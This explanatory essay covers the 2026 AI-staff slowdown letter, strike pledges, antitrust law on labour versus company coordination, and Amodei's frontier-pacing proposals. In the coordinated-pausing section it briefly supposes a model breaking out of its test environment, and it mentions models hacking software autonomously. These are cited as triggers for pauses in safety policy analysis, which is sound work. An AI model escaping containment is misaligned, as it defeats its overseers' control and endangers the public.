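These shares are rough, though not by enough to turn 4% into a majority. LinkedIn can still list people as employees after they leave, and it misses staff who never joined the site. Huxiu estimated that about one in four of Anthropic's staff had signed, which would mean the company had only about 2,100 people. Some of the Google signers work outside DeepMind, so DeepMind's true share is probably below 1.9%. Trask also counted signers by searching the web page for each company's name, which can count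 a person twice if their job title includes the name too.

Senior people signed at a much higher rate. They included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* also lists Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, so their staff had little reason to fear punishment for signing, and some may have thought it would please their boss. That could partly explain why Anthropic's share is so high, though the company also attracts people who worry about AI risk. Some Anthropic employees signed anonymously even with Amodei's name near the top, perhaps because they worried about future employers or strangers online.

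### Why the July letter isn't a mandate to stop work

The signers asked a government to help prepare for a slowdown that might never happen, but nobody asked them whether they would stop work. Gold's CNN report, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, went further than the text they signed. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, as saying that "they don't want a pause".

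Some signers plainly want a stoppage, or something close to it. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote beside his signature, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." But Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that signing didn't mean agreeing with the other signers. The list also includes Jacob Coxon and Sofia Liguori, who both resigned that autumn. A count of signatures treats Coxon and Hadfield alike, so it can't predict how many people would join a strike.

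The signers also had no common employer. According to Metz and Ghaffary in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*, they came from nearly a dozen companies and included consultants, recruiters and salespeople as well as researchers. The commenters wrote in a personal capacity. A strike needs an employer on the other side, but here one of the employers had signed. Former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky objected, "It is their company. They could just stop," as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. That's a fair challenge to Amodei, at least about Anthropic's own work, but not to an engineer who can't tell the company what to train.

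The letter did create common knowledge, meaning that the signers shared a concern and each knew that the others knew this too. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave this as his reason for signing. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, wrote that coordination becomes possible once people in different labs and countries can see that the rest also want to slow down.

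### When everyone waits for someone else

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, explains why this kind of knowledge matters. In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will.

An employee's threshold is the number of colleagues who must have stopped work before that employee will join. If 100 employees have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the one with a threshold of 0 stops alone. The one with a threshold of 1 sees this and joins, which is enough for the one with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 have stopped.

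If the second person's threshold changes from 1 to 2, the first person still stops work, but nobody follows, because everyone else is waiting for at least two strikers and can see only one. The number of strikers falls from 100 to one, although the average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51.

A manager would probably conclude that the first workforce was furious and the second was content, although 99 of the 100 people are the same in both. So when Liguori stopped work alone in April 2026, managers couldn't safely infer that her colleagues were unwilling to stop, because some may have been waiting for a second person to do so.

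People don't give all their colleagues equal weight. A respected team leader may persuade more people to join than ten strangers would, and someone who has just seen three colleagues dismissed may suddenly raise their threshold. But the basic problem remains, and a letter about general concerns only partly solves it, because it doesn't show how many others would act.

### Conditional pledges

A conditional pledge is a promise to act that binds only if a stated number of people make it. Suppose organisers ask the group that got stuck at one striker to promise to stop work if at least 60 people sign. Everyone with a threshold of 59 or less can safely agree, because they would have 59 others with them. There are exactly 60 such people, so the pledge takes effect. The person with a threshold of 60 then sees 60 strikers and joins, and the rest follow one by one until all 100 have stopped. A pledge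 among the first three people would have been enough in this group.

If only 40 people sign, the pledge misses its target and nobody has to stop work. If the names have stayed secret, managers can't identify the signers to punish them. But a pledge can also fail after it reaches its target.

Some people may sign without meaning it, or to find out who else has signed. Suppose 60 people promise to stop work. The first will stop alone, the second will stop if one other person does, the third if two others do, and so on. If the second through eleventh don't mean it, only 50 people stop. Ten of those 50 need at least 50 others and have only 49, so they go back to work. That leaves 40, which is too few for another ten, and the strike keeps shrinking until only the first person is left. A strike is safer when each signer needs fewer others than have signed. If 80 people sign and each needs only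 60 others, 19 can drop out and the rest will carry on.

Sincere signers also change their minds. The Free State Project asked libertarians to promise to move to one American state, later chosen to be New Hampshire, once 20,000 had promised. It reached that number in February 2016 and gave people five years to move, but by 2022 only about 6,000 had. Stopping work for a week is much easier than moving house, but strikers lose pay, and a colleague who signs and then keeps working benefits equally if the strike succeeds.

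The list of signers is a danger because it names the people most willing to strike. An organiser could leak it, or a court could order someone to hand it over. Callisto, an American non-profit, has dealt with a similar problem in reports of sexual assault by keeping each report encrypted and acting on it only if another person names the same offender. Organisers of a strike pledge could likewise encrypt the names and divide the key among several trustees, so that no single trustee could open the list before the pledge reached its target. They would still have to decide whether to publish a running total. A rising total encourages people to sign, but if it stays at 12 out of 1,000 for six months, managers learn that they have little to fear.

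No staff at an AI company appear to have publicly made a conditional pledge to stop work. But the protest group Stop the AI Race, which brought about 400 people to AI offices in San Francisco on 11 July 2026, has asked every major lab's chief executive to promise to pause "if every other major lab in the world credibly does the same", according to Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026).

The closest example among staff is a union drive at Meta in London. Bansal describes an organiser there who changed their name on the company's internal platforms to "Union Rep" and told colleagues that 500 people had to sign up to win recognition. Recruits can see from a public target like that how many others the organisers hope to sign up. But it doesn't protect the first people to join, because they become union members straight away, even if the drive never reaches 500.

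## Why may workers combine when competing companies may not?

Competition law bans most agreements between competing companies to stop work together, but it does not ban most strikes. Companies that promise each other to stop once enough of them sign up may be committing a crime, even though staff planning a strike can make the same promise. Both groups withhold something that customers want, and a strike can harm customers just as much. The rule that protects workers is called the labour exemption, and it depends far more on who makes the agreement than on their reasons for making it.

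### What the Sherman Act forbids

American competition law, or antitrust law, starts from section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which outlaws "every" contract, combination or conspiracy in restraint of trade. People who break it can go to prison for up to ten years, and businesses harmed by a violation can sue for three times their losses.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans "every" contract in restraint of trade, but courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints. Even a baker's contract to supply a café restrains trade a little, because the baker can't sell the same loaves to anyone else. The U.S. Supreme Court pointed out in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) that section 1, read literally, would outlaw the whole of private contract law.

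They are most suspicious of horizontal agreements, which are agreements between competing companies. An agreement between two bakeries on the price of bread is horizontal, but one between a bakery and a flour mill on the price of flour is not. The joint slowdown that several AI executives backed in September 2026 would also be a horizontal agreement.

Courts condemn some agreements between competitors outright, or "per se", without asking what harm they did. Holland & Knight puts price fixing, dividing up markets, rigging bids and restricting output in this category. Companies can't defend such an agreement by showing that the price was fair or that they were too small to affect the market. The rule exists partly to save courts from a long economic investigation in every case.

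For other agreements, courts apply the "rule of reason", looking at the particular business, the history of the agreement and its likely effects. The rule grew out of a 1711 English case in which the seller of a bakery had promised not to compete with the buyer in the same area for a limited time. Customers lost a possible second bakery for a while, but few people would buy a bakery if the seller could open another one next door.

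Despite its name, the rule of reason lets companies argue only about whether an agreement helps or harms competition, however reasonable their other arguments may be. Two companies might say that joint research will bring a new drug to market sooner, but they can't argue that the public would be better off with less competition. The Supreme Court says that companies should take that argument to Congress, which has made exceptions for farm cooperatives and insurers, among others.

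### How American workers got their exemption

The Sherman Act had no exception for workers, which mattered greatly when the hatters' union came into conflict with Dietrich Loewe, a hat maker in Danbury, Connecticut. By 1902 the union, with about 9,000 members, had got 70 of the country's 82 makers of fur hats to run unionised factories. Loewe was among those who refused and, according to the encyclopedia entry *Danbury Hatters' Case*, preferred to undercut his competitors by paying lower wages. The union called a strike and a national boycott, and its agents threatened to boycott wholesalers as far away as San Francisco if they sold Loewe's hats.

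In *Loewe v. Lawlor* (1908), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Loewe could sue members of the hatters' union under the Sherman Act. The Court reasoned that the Act covered "every" combination in restraint of trade, and that Congress had rejected several attempts to exempt farmers and labourers. Loewe eventually won about $250,000 from individual union members.

Congress responded with the Clayton Act of 1914. In section 6 it declared that "the labor of a human being is not a commodity or article of commerce", and that antitrust law doesn't forbid unions to exist or pursue their legitimate aims. It also stopped federal courts from banning peaceful strikes over terms of employment. Many people called the Act labour's Magna Carta. But the Supreme Court soon ruled that the Act protected only workers in a dispute with their own employer, so a boycott like the hatters' was still illegal.

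Congress tried again with the *Norris-LaGuardia Act* (1932). It barred federal courts from issuing injunctions against people who refuse to work "singly or in concert" in a labour dispute. It also defined a labour dispute broadly enough to cover people in the same industry who work for different employers. But prosecutors could still argue that the Act limited only injunctions and that strikers could go to prison.

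A case that began at the Anheuser-Busch brewery in St Louis settled the matter. In 1939 the machinists' and carpenters' unions there both claimed the job of putting up and taking down machinery, and the company gave it to the machinists. The carpenters had agreed to take such disputes to arbitration, but instead they went on strike, picketed the brewery and asked their friends not to drink its beer. The government charged four of their officials under the Sherman Act.

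In *United States v. Hutcheson* (1941), the U.S. Supreme Court read the Sherman, Clayton and Norris-LaGuardia Acts together and threw out the charges. It concluded that a union's ordinary tactics are lawful as long as it "acts in its self-interest and does not combine with non-labor groups", and that judges should not ask whether a strike is wise, right or unselfish. Courts therefore pay little attention to motives on either side, so companies can't defend a price-fixing agreement by pointing to a good cause, and a strike doesn't become illegal under competition law because its cause is bad.

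Four years later, in *Hunt v. Crumboch*, a union's members refused to work with a haulage company, which lost its business as a result. The Supreme Court ruled against the company, but noted that its competitors would have broken the Sherman Act if they had joined together to cut off its supplies.

### Do the reasons for the difference hold up?

Congress's slogan that labour is not a commodity is the weakest reason. People buy and sell labour every day, and Section 6 also protects farmers' organisations, even though wheat is a commodity. The idea behind the slogan is better. A court that orders people back to work comes close to forcing them to labour, while one that orders a company to sell its hats is dealing only with property. This is a reason for courts to hesitate before banning strikes, but it doesn't explain why a union should be free to organise a boycott of a company's hats.

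Congress gave a stronger reason in 1932: workers need to combine to offset their employers' bargaining power. A company is itself a combination, because the law lets thousands of shareholders pool their money and act as one, while the company deals with each worker separately. Congress described the worker without a union as "commonly helpless to exercise actual liberty of contract". Since the law already lets owners combine, it seems fair to let workers combine too.

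Like the philosophers' argument from bargaining power, this argument fits AI researchers poorly. But the exemption doesn't depend on need. Courts don't check how much strikers earn or whether a cartel's members are struggling. A small shop facing a giant supplier may need to combine with others more than a well-paid engineer does, yet shopkeepers can't jointly refuse to buy from the supplier until it cuts its prices. So this argument justifies an exemption for workers in general, but it is a rather crude way to decide who may combine.

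Union members can vote and leave, as defenders of unions also point out, but so can companies in a cartel. Neither kind of vote shows that customers consent, and customers are worse off when the companies are unanimous.

Suppose a town has four bakeries. Each bakes 250 loaves a day at a cost of $3 each and sells them for $4, making a daily profit of $250. The bakeries then agree to bake only 200 loaves a day each. Bread is now scarcer, so the price rises to $5.

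| | Before the agreement | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Loaves sold in the town | 1,000 | 800 |
| Price of a loaf | $4 | $5 |
| Daily profit of each bakery | $250 | $400 |

If one of the four bakeries refuses to join the agreement, it can bake more and charge less, and customers can go there. The agreement will probably collapse, so the dissenting bakery protects the public. A unanimous mandate among the bakeries removes that protection, because customers then have nowhere else to go.

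The best reason for treating companies differently is that they can gain from the restriction itself, as the bakeries do. Each makes $150 more a day by baking less, so all four would like the agreement to last forever. If their bakers go on strike instead, the bakers lose wages every day, so they want the strike to end as soon as they can get an acceptable offer. Those lost wages limit how often workers strike and how long they can stay out.

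The contrast is less sharp once the strike is over. If the bakers win a large pay rise, bread may cost more for years, which was Hayek's complaint about unions. In *Allen Bradley Co. v. Local Union No. 3* (1945), the Supreme Court accepted that many lawful union activities restrain trade, and said Congress had evidently decided it could keep markets competitive by aiming antitrust law mainly at businesses. The exemption is thus a political choice to accept some harm to customers for the sake of workers' bargaining power, and the arguments for it make that choice reasonable.

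### When engineers argued that competition was unsafe

The National Society of Professional Engineers, whose code requires engineers to put public safety first, used to forbid its members to compete on price. Under a 1964 rule, they couldn't give clients any figure that would let them compare engineers' fees. A client had to choose an engineer before negotiating the fee. The government sued the society in 1972.

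The society defended its rule on grounds of safety:

1. It takes a lot of time to design a structure that is both economical and sound.
2. If engineers have to bid against each other, they will offer to do the job for less.
3. To make the lower fee pay, they will spend less time on the design.
4. Some of their buildings and bridges will then be dangerous.

The trial court never investigated whether this was true, and the Supreme Court held that it didn't need to. The society's argument depended on the rule keeping fees up, since otherwise the rule couldn't have protected anyone, and the Sherman Act prohibited keeping fees up by agreement. The Court added that cars, drugs, food and countless other things can injure people if companies make them badly, so an exception for dangerous products would amount to a repeal of the Act.

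An individual engineer could still refuse to bid, and a client who cared about safety could still ignore price, but the society broke the law by making that decision for everyone. The Court also left room for narrower rules, such as one against deceptively low bids, which the society could ask for permission to adopt. Courts had already allowed a maker of professional hair products to stop wholesalers from selling them to the general public, because the aim was to prevent injuries and the restriction didn't harm competition. Justice Harry Blackmun agreed that the engineers' rule went too far but wanted to leave the professions more flexibility.

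The Court's faith in competition is most convincing when the buyer bears the risk and can judge the product. People who live below a dam don't choose its engineer, and they don't benefit from a lower fee. The better argument for the ruling is that engineers shouldn't decide how much competition is safe for the public, because they profit from having less. Congress can decide that instead, but if it does nothing, the people below the dam have neither the engineers' rule nor a law to replace it.

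### The lawyers who went on strike

In the early 1980s about 100 self-employed lawyers in Washington, DC, handled most of the court appointments to defend people who couldn't afford a lawyer. The city paid them $30 an hour in court and $20 an hour outside it, under limits that dated from 1970. When they lobbied for more, the mayor sympathised but said there was no money.

In August 1983 the lawyers resolved to take no new cases after 6 September unless their fees went up. Most of them signed a petition announcing this, and about 90% of the regulars stopped taking cases. Within ten days, senior figures in the court system believed it was close to collapse. The mayor then offered to raise fees to $35 an hour immediately and to support a larger rise later. More than 100 lawyers met on 19 September and voted to accept.

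The lawyers had a stronger mandate than most unions have. They had tried milder means, made the decision together and signed it, and nearly all of them kept to it. They also made a demand the city could meet, and voted on when to stop. But the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, brought a case against their association, and the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the lawyers in *Federal Trade Commission v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990).

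The Court was willing to assume that the old fees were unreasonably low, that better pay had led to better defence work, and that the lawyers would have got no rise without the boycott. It held that none of this mattered, because the lawyers were separate businesses competing for the same work and had jointly withheld their services to force up the price. The FTC estimated that the higher fees would cost the city an extra $4 million to $5 million a year. The city had paid about $4.6 million in total in 1982.

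All nine justices agreed that neither the antitrust laws nor the right to free speech automatically protected the boycott. Justice Brennan, joined by Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissented on whether the FTC could condemn it outright. The dissenters had a point, because these lawyers were in much the same position as employees. The lawyers got almost all their income from this work, and their one customer set the price. If the same 100 people had been employees of a private law firm, they could have stopped work together for higher pay without breaking the Sherman Act.

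At least one American court has since ruled that the form of the contract is not decisive. In 2022 a federal appeals court held that jockeys in Puerto Rico, though independent contractors, could jointly refuse to race until they were paid more, because the dispute was about pay for their own labour. That ruling binds courts in only one part of the country, so an AI company's freelance consultants elsewhere would be unwise to assume that they can join a strike by its employees.

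### How Europe treats the self-employed

European Union law also bans agreements between businesses that restrict competition, and its exception for workers comes mainly from a pension case. Albany, a textile company in the Netherlands, objected to paying into an industry-wide pension fund that employers and unions had set up together. In 1999 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that collective agreements between employers and workers fall outside competition law if they aim to improve pay and working conditions. The court said such agreements inevitably restrict competition to some extent but couldn't achieve their social aims otherwise.

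A Dutch union negotiated minimum fees for substitute orchestra musicians, some of whom were self-employed. In 2014 the Court of Justice decided that the exception covered the self-employed substitutes only if they were "false self-employed", meaning that in practice they worked like employees.

In 2022 the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, issued guidelines for people who work alone and depend mainly on their own labour. Under the guidelines, they may bargain collectively over working conditions if their position is comparable to that of employees, for instance because they get at least half of their work income from one customer. The Commission also said it wouldn't act against certain deals between solo workers and much larger customers, even when the workers don't meet that test.

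The Washington lawyers might well have qualified, because they relied on one source of work for nearly all their income. Their boycott would have been harder to defend than their wish to bargain, since the guidelines allow the self-employed to jointly refuse work only if the refusal is necessary and proportionate for reaching a collective agreement. This condition is closer to the philosophers' tests for a legitimate strike than anything in *Hutcheson*.

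### Asking the government for help

The lawyers also invoked their constitutional right to petition the government, because they wanted the city council to pass a law raising their fees.

Companies can rely on that right even when their motives are selfish. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), railway companies had run a joint publicity campaign for laws that would damage the trucking industry. The Supreme Court held that the campaign didn't break the Sherman Act. Any harm to the truckers would come from the legislature, which was free to reject the proposed laws.

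The lawyers had asked for a law and stopped supplying their services until they got one, and the boycott would have disrupted the courts whether or not the council ever acted. The Supreme Court held that competitors may lobby together for a law that restrains trade, but may not agree to restrain trade themselves to get a law passed. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore took little antitrust risk when they endorsed the July 2026 letter, which only asked the US government to act.

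Some political boycotts are protected too. In the 1960s, Black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, stopped shopping at white-owned businesses to demand equal treatment. Merchants sued for their losses, and in 1982 the Supreme Court ruled that the nonviolent parts of the boycott were protected political activity. The lawyers cited this case because they said they too were defending constitutional rights. The Court answered that the residents had sought no special advantage for themselves, while the lawyers wanted a pay rise.

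That distinction is fair to the residents but hard to apply to almost everyone else, because people often have mixed motives. It does suggest asking whether any group of companies that stops work for the public good would still want to stop if it couldn't profit from doing so.

### When a union joins with employers

Workers can lose their exemption by joining with businesses to limit competition. In the 1930s Local 3, an electricians' union in New York City, wanted more jobs for its members, some of whom made electrical equipment while others installed it. The union used strikes and boycotts to get building contractors to agree to buy equipment only from local manufacturers who employed its members. It also got those manufacturers to agree to sell in the city only to contractors who employed its members.

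Over time the three groups began to control the market together. They set up joint agencies to boycott any local business that wouldn't cooperate, and they kept out equipment from elsewhere. Union members got higher wages and shorter hours. New Yorkers paid high prices for equipment, while some manufacturers sold identical goods outside the city for far less.

Manufacturers from outside New York sued, and in *Allen Bradley* the Supreme Court decided that the union had broken the Sherman Act by joining a scheme in which businesses agreed with one another to shut out competitors and raise prices. If the union had acted alone, its strikes and boycotts would have been lawful, even if they had raised prices. The Court also assumed that a single agreement in which an employer promised not to buy certain goods could have been lawful.

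Justice Owen Roberts thought this distinction was artificial. Many of the manufacturers, he wrote, had given in to the union one by one without conspiring with anyone. As he understood the ruling, a union could still close a city's market to outside goods as long as it signed a separate contract with each employer, and New Yorkers would pay the same inflated prices.

He was right about the prices, but separate contracts are less stable. An employer that has signed only with the union can change its terms when the contract runs out, whereas one that has also promised its competitors to keep those terms can expect them to retaliate if it doesn't. Also, without the ruling, companies that wanted to fix prices would only need to find a union willing to help.

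### Staff, chief executives and companies stop together

Suppose staff at four competing AI companies want the right to refuse work on any new training run that outside evaluators haven't checked, and all large training runs at the four companies stop for two weeks. The law differs between the versions below, even though the effect on customers is the same in each.

**Only the staff stop.** Employees at each company put the demand to their own managers and agree among themselves to stop on the same day. American competition law should permit this, because they all work in one industry, no business has joined them, and the demand concerns their working conditions. Even a partly political motive need not remove this protection. The dockworkers who refused to handle Soviet cargo broke labour law's separate rules on secondary strikes, but in another case from 1982 the Supreme Court held that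 the Norris-LaGuardia Act could still protect them from an injunction.

**The chief executives join the researchers.** A senior researcher who manages a team can probably take part without endangering the exemption. In a 1968 case about orchestra leaders who hired other musicians, the Supreme Court treated the leaders as part of the labour group because they competed with ordinary players for work and their terms affected players' wages. That reasoning probably doesn't extend to a chief executive, who doesn't compete with researchers for jobs and controls what the company does.

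One chief executive could safely accept the staff's demand, since settling a dispute with one's own employees is a normal part of business. The other three could do the same if each decided independently. American courts don't treat similar behaviour as an agreement without further evidence of one. But if all four join the organisers' video call and promise to stop together, that promise is the evidence. The staff could then lose their exemption too, as Local 3 did. Organisers who want to keep the exemption should negotiate with each company separately and not pass assurances between them.

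**The companies agree to match the stop.** Now each company promises the other three that it won't train a large model until they all resume. No employee has to refuse anything. This is a horizontal agreement to limit what competitors produce, and the labour exemption doesn't cover it. Like the engineers, the companies couldn't rely on public safety as a defence in itself. Unanimous votes by all four boards wouldn't help, because customers would have no fifth company of the same kind to turn to.

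The reasons for the rule apply less well here than they do to bread. A stop might cost the four companies money, as a strike costs workers their wages, because they would still be paying for idle data centres. But it might also save each of them the billions it would spend to keep up with the others, and give them time to sell their existing models at a better price. Outsiders would find it hard to tell which effect was larger, and the companies would have a strong incentive to describe the stop as a sacrifice.

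Employers may sometimes combine lawfully when they bargain with a union as a group. In *Brown v. Pro Football* (1996), American football clubs negotiated jointly with the players' union over pay for reserve players. When the talks failed, the clubs together imposed a wage of $1,000 a week. The Supreme Court held that competition law didn't apply, because joint bargaining over wages and working conditions can't function if employers risk a lawsuit whenever they act together.

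The four AI companies could try to take the same route if their staff had unions that wanted to bargain with all four at once. An agreement that nobody has to work on an unchecked training run might well qualify, because it is about what employees must do. If the companies also promised one another not to use volunteers, or not to release a new model before a certain date, they would be in the same position as New York's electrical manufacturers.

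## What would make a joint slowdown by AI companies legitimate?

American competition law lets an AI company slow down by itself, and it may let several companies settle jointly with a union. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that competitors coordinate how fast they improve their models, with no union involved and no law requiring it. Customers, smaller rivals and the public would have to trust the companies' stated reasons for coordinating.

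### Amodei's three steps

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes, as a first step, placing outside evaluators inside each company with roughly the access an employee has. They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators station inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step immediately.

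In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". For example, Holland & Knight describes a checkpoint where a developer whose model can break into software on its own at a certain success rate must pass stated safety checks before going further. Companies might also limit the computing power they use for training, or how far they let AI improve other AI. Amodei concedes that some of this is "legally challenging". The third step would bring in authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify that they comply.

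Sam Altman replied the same day that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) reproduces his post. Elon Musk, whose AI company is now called SpaceXAI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed publicly. Altman's only specific promise, to admit evaluators, concerned the first step, which needs no coordination.

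On 30 November Amodei turned from agreements to laws. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines five rules for companies at or near the frontier:

- They assess risks before they train a model or use it internally, as well as before they sell it.
- A government agency or a licensed third party tests their models and can block dangerous ones.
- They admit embedded evaluators.
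- They wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor.
- An agency can block training or release if a model's abilities outrun its safeguards.

Anthropic also acted alone. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), it postponed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model from November to January, and will wait longer if its safeguards aren't ready. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, and is moving more than 100 others. In La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, Amodei says that no security incident caused the delay.

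Anthropic will also try out a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to make the next one more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a 90-day wait. A company that waited 90 days while its rivals waited 14 would lose nearly eleven weeks to them with each new model, which is presumably why he wants the longer wait to bind everyone.

### An earlier design: coordinated pausing

In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, researchers in AI governance, proposed a more mechanical scheme in *Coordinated Pausing*. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, summarises how it would work:

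1. Someone tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
3. Other developers hear about the failure and pause work on similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the dangerous capability and find ways to control it.
5. Work resumes once the models meet defined safety thresholds.

Amodei's two proposed legal limits differ from this scheme mainly in who has to stop.

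| | Coordinated pausing (2023) | Amodei's waiting period (2026) | Amodei's safety thresholds (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | A model fails a test for dangerous capabilities | A company trains a much more capable model | A model passes a set level of ability without matching safeguards |
| Who has to stop | Its developer, then others with similar models | Only its developer, and only from using it to improve the next model | Only its developer |
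| What ends it | The models meet safety thresholds | 60 to 90 days pass, unless an agency extends the wait | The safeguards meet the required standard |

Suppose one company's model learns to break out of its test environment, and a competitor is training a similar model. Both companies would stop under coordinated pausing, which makes sense if the second model is likely to have the same flaw. Amodei's rules would let the competitor continue until its own model crossed a threshold. Coordinated pausing therefore protects the public sooner, but it also stops more companies on less evidence.

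Alaga and Schuett considered four versions of a joint pause, and who decides that work may resume depends on the version. In the voluntary version, each developer decides for itself under public pressure. In the second, the developers sign a contract with one another. In the third, each developer signs separately with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. The fourth would make pauses a legal requirement. Felstead sees little antitrust risk in the voluntary version and a great deal in the contract. He thinks the auditor version is easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still halt another's work. The features that would make a pause effective, such as notification and penalties for leaving, are also evidence that the competitors have an agreement.

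Competitors could also manipulate the trigger for a slowdown. A company whose latest model is selling well could report an alarming test result just as rivals were about to overtake it, and those rivals would have a reason not to test. So no competitor should decide whether a model has failed.

### Can a company prevent the harm alone?

Supporters of a joint slowdown say a company that slows down alone achieves little, because the others carry on. Felstead points out that tens of thousands of people signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, but no lab paused. Amodei argues that a pause would have made little sense then, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He now thinks an extra year or two of safety work would greatly reduce the risk.

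Whether companies need a binding agreement depends on what each company wants. Suppose two companies can each slow down or race. The scores below show how good each outcome is for one company, counting both profit and safety.

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows | 4 | 0 |
| Company races | 3 | 2 |

In a simple model with two AI companies, each scores 4 if both slow down, 3 if only its rival does, 2 if both race, and 0 if it slows down alone. A company that thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p* expects to score 4*p* by slowing down and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2, by racing. Slowing down is therefore better when *p* is above two-thirds, so the two companies can slow down without any threat of punishment if each has good evidence that the other will too.

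If the 3 is changed to a 5, racing past a cautious rival becomes the most attractive outcome. Racing then scores 3*p* + 2, which is always more than the 4*p* for slowing down. Even a company that is certain its rival has slowed will race, so evidence no longer helps and only a penalty would change its decision.

Anthropic has said it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. That fits the first set of scores, but a company with the second set would have good reason to say the same. If the first set is right for all the leading companies, a joint slowdown could rely largely on embedded evaluators. Each company could publish its evaluators' findings, and the others could decide separately whether to slow down. If the second set is right for even one of them, the slowdown probably needs a law.

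But the quality of evaluators' evidence depends on their access. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi says that the labs have let evaluators in but haven't given them the full access an employee has, partly because the labs have intellectual property to hide.

### Does slowing down protect the leaders?

The timing of Amodei's call for a slowdown is a good reason to check Anthropic's motives, but it doesn't prove what they were. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, about two months after the call. Critics can say that a company about to sell shares would like its rivals to slow down and would like to look responsible. But investors who want fast growth have little reason to welcome a delayed model. *Страх от загуба на контрол*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Actualno, reports that Anthropic repeatedly warned investors that it would have to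 balance safety against its commercial interests.

The effect on competitors matters more. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few commercially aligned companies shouldn't write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

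Amodei's waiting period might help smaller companies. It would apply only at or near the frontier, so a company well behind could keep working at full speed while the leaders waited. But the cost of complying would favour the leaders. If evaluators, audits and secure data centres cost $50 million a year, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion and 10% for one that earns $500 million. A slowdown that let the leaders set expensive entry requirements would protect them from competition, even if every requirement had a safety reason.

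Amodei wants companies to protect their models' weights, the numbers needed to run a model, from theft. Developers who publish their weights can't do that, so making weight security a condition of training frontier models would in effect ban open frontier models. There may be good reasons for such a ban, since nobody can recall published weights, but companies that sell access to closed models shouldn't be the ones to impose it.

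Chinese companies have the least reason to accept the proposal. The second step leaves them out, and InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei also wants to block chip exports to China and cut off its remote access to data centres. He argues that a larger American lead would give American companies time to be careful. That is reasonable as a strategy, but people in China could fairly see it as a plan to keep their country behind. The third step requires their government's cooperation, which will be harder to get while the export controls are in force.

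Some people object that the slowdown would be too mild. Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligent AI permanently, wants lawmakers to "ban AI too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. On this view, slowing down gives the companies a respectable way to keep building something they should not build at all.

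### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that subscribers will get less for their money, as Huamani reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

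The plaintiffs' evidence so far is public: the essay, the rivals' replies the same day, and the July letter from AI staff, which mentioned "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The letter is weak evidence because its signers asked the government to act, which competitors may legally do together. The replies are more useful, since Amodei had openly proposed coordination between companies. But a company can agree with an essay without promising to act on it, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both continued to release new models.

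The plaintiffs would have a stronger case with private messages in which the companies agreed on what each would hold back. They know where to look, because Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said in September that the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, which relays a Bloomberg report, says that the talks appeared to concern safety cooperation rather than a broader slowdown.

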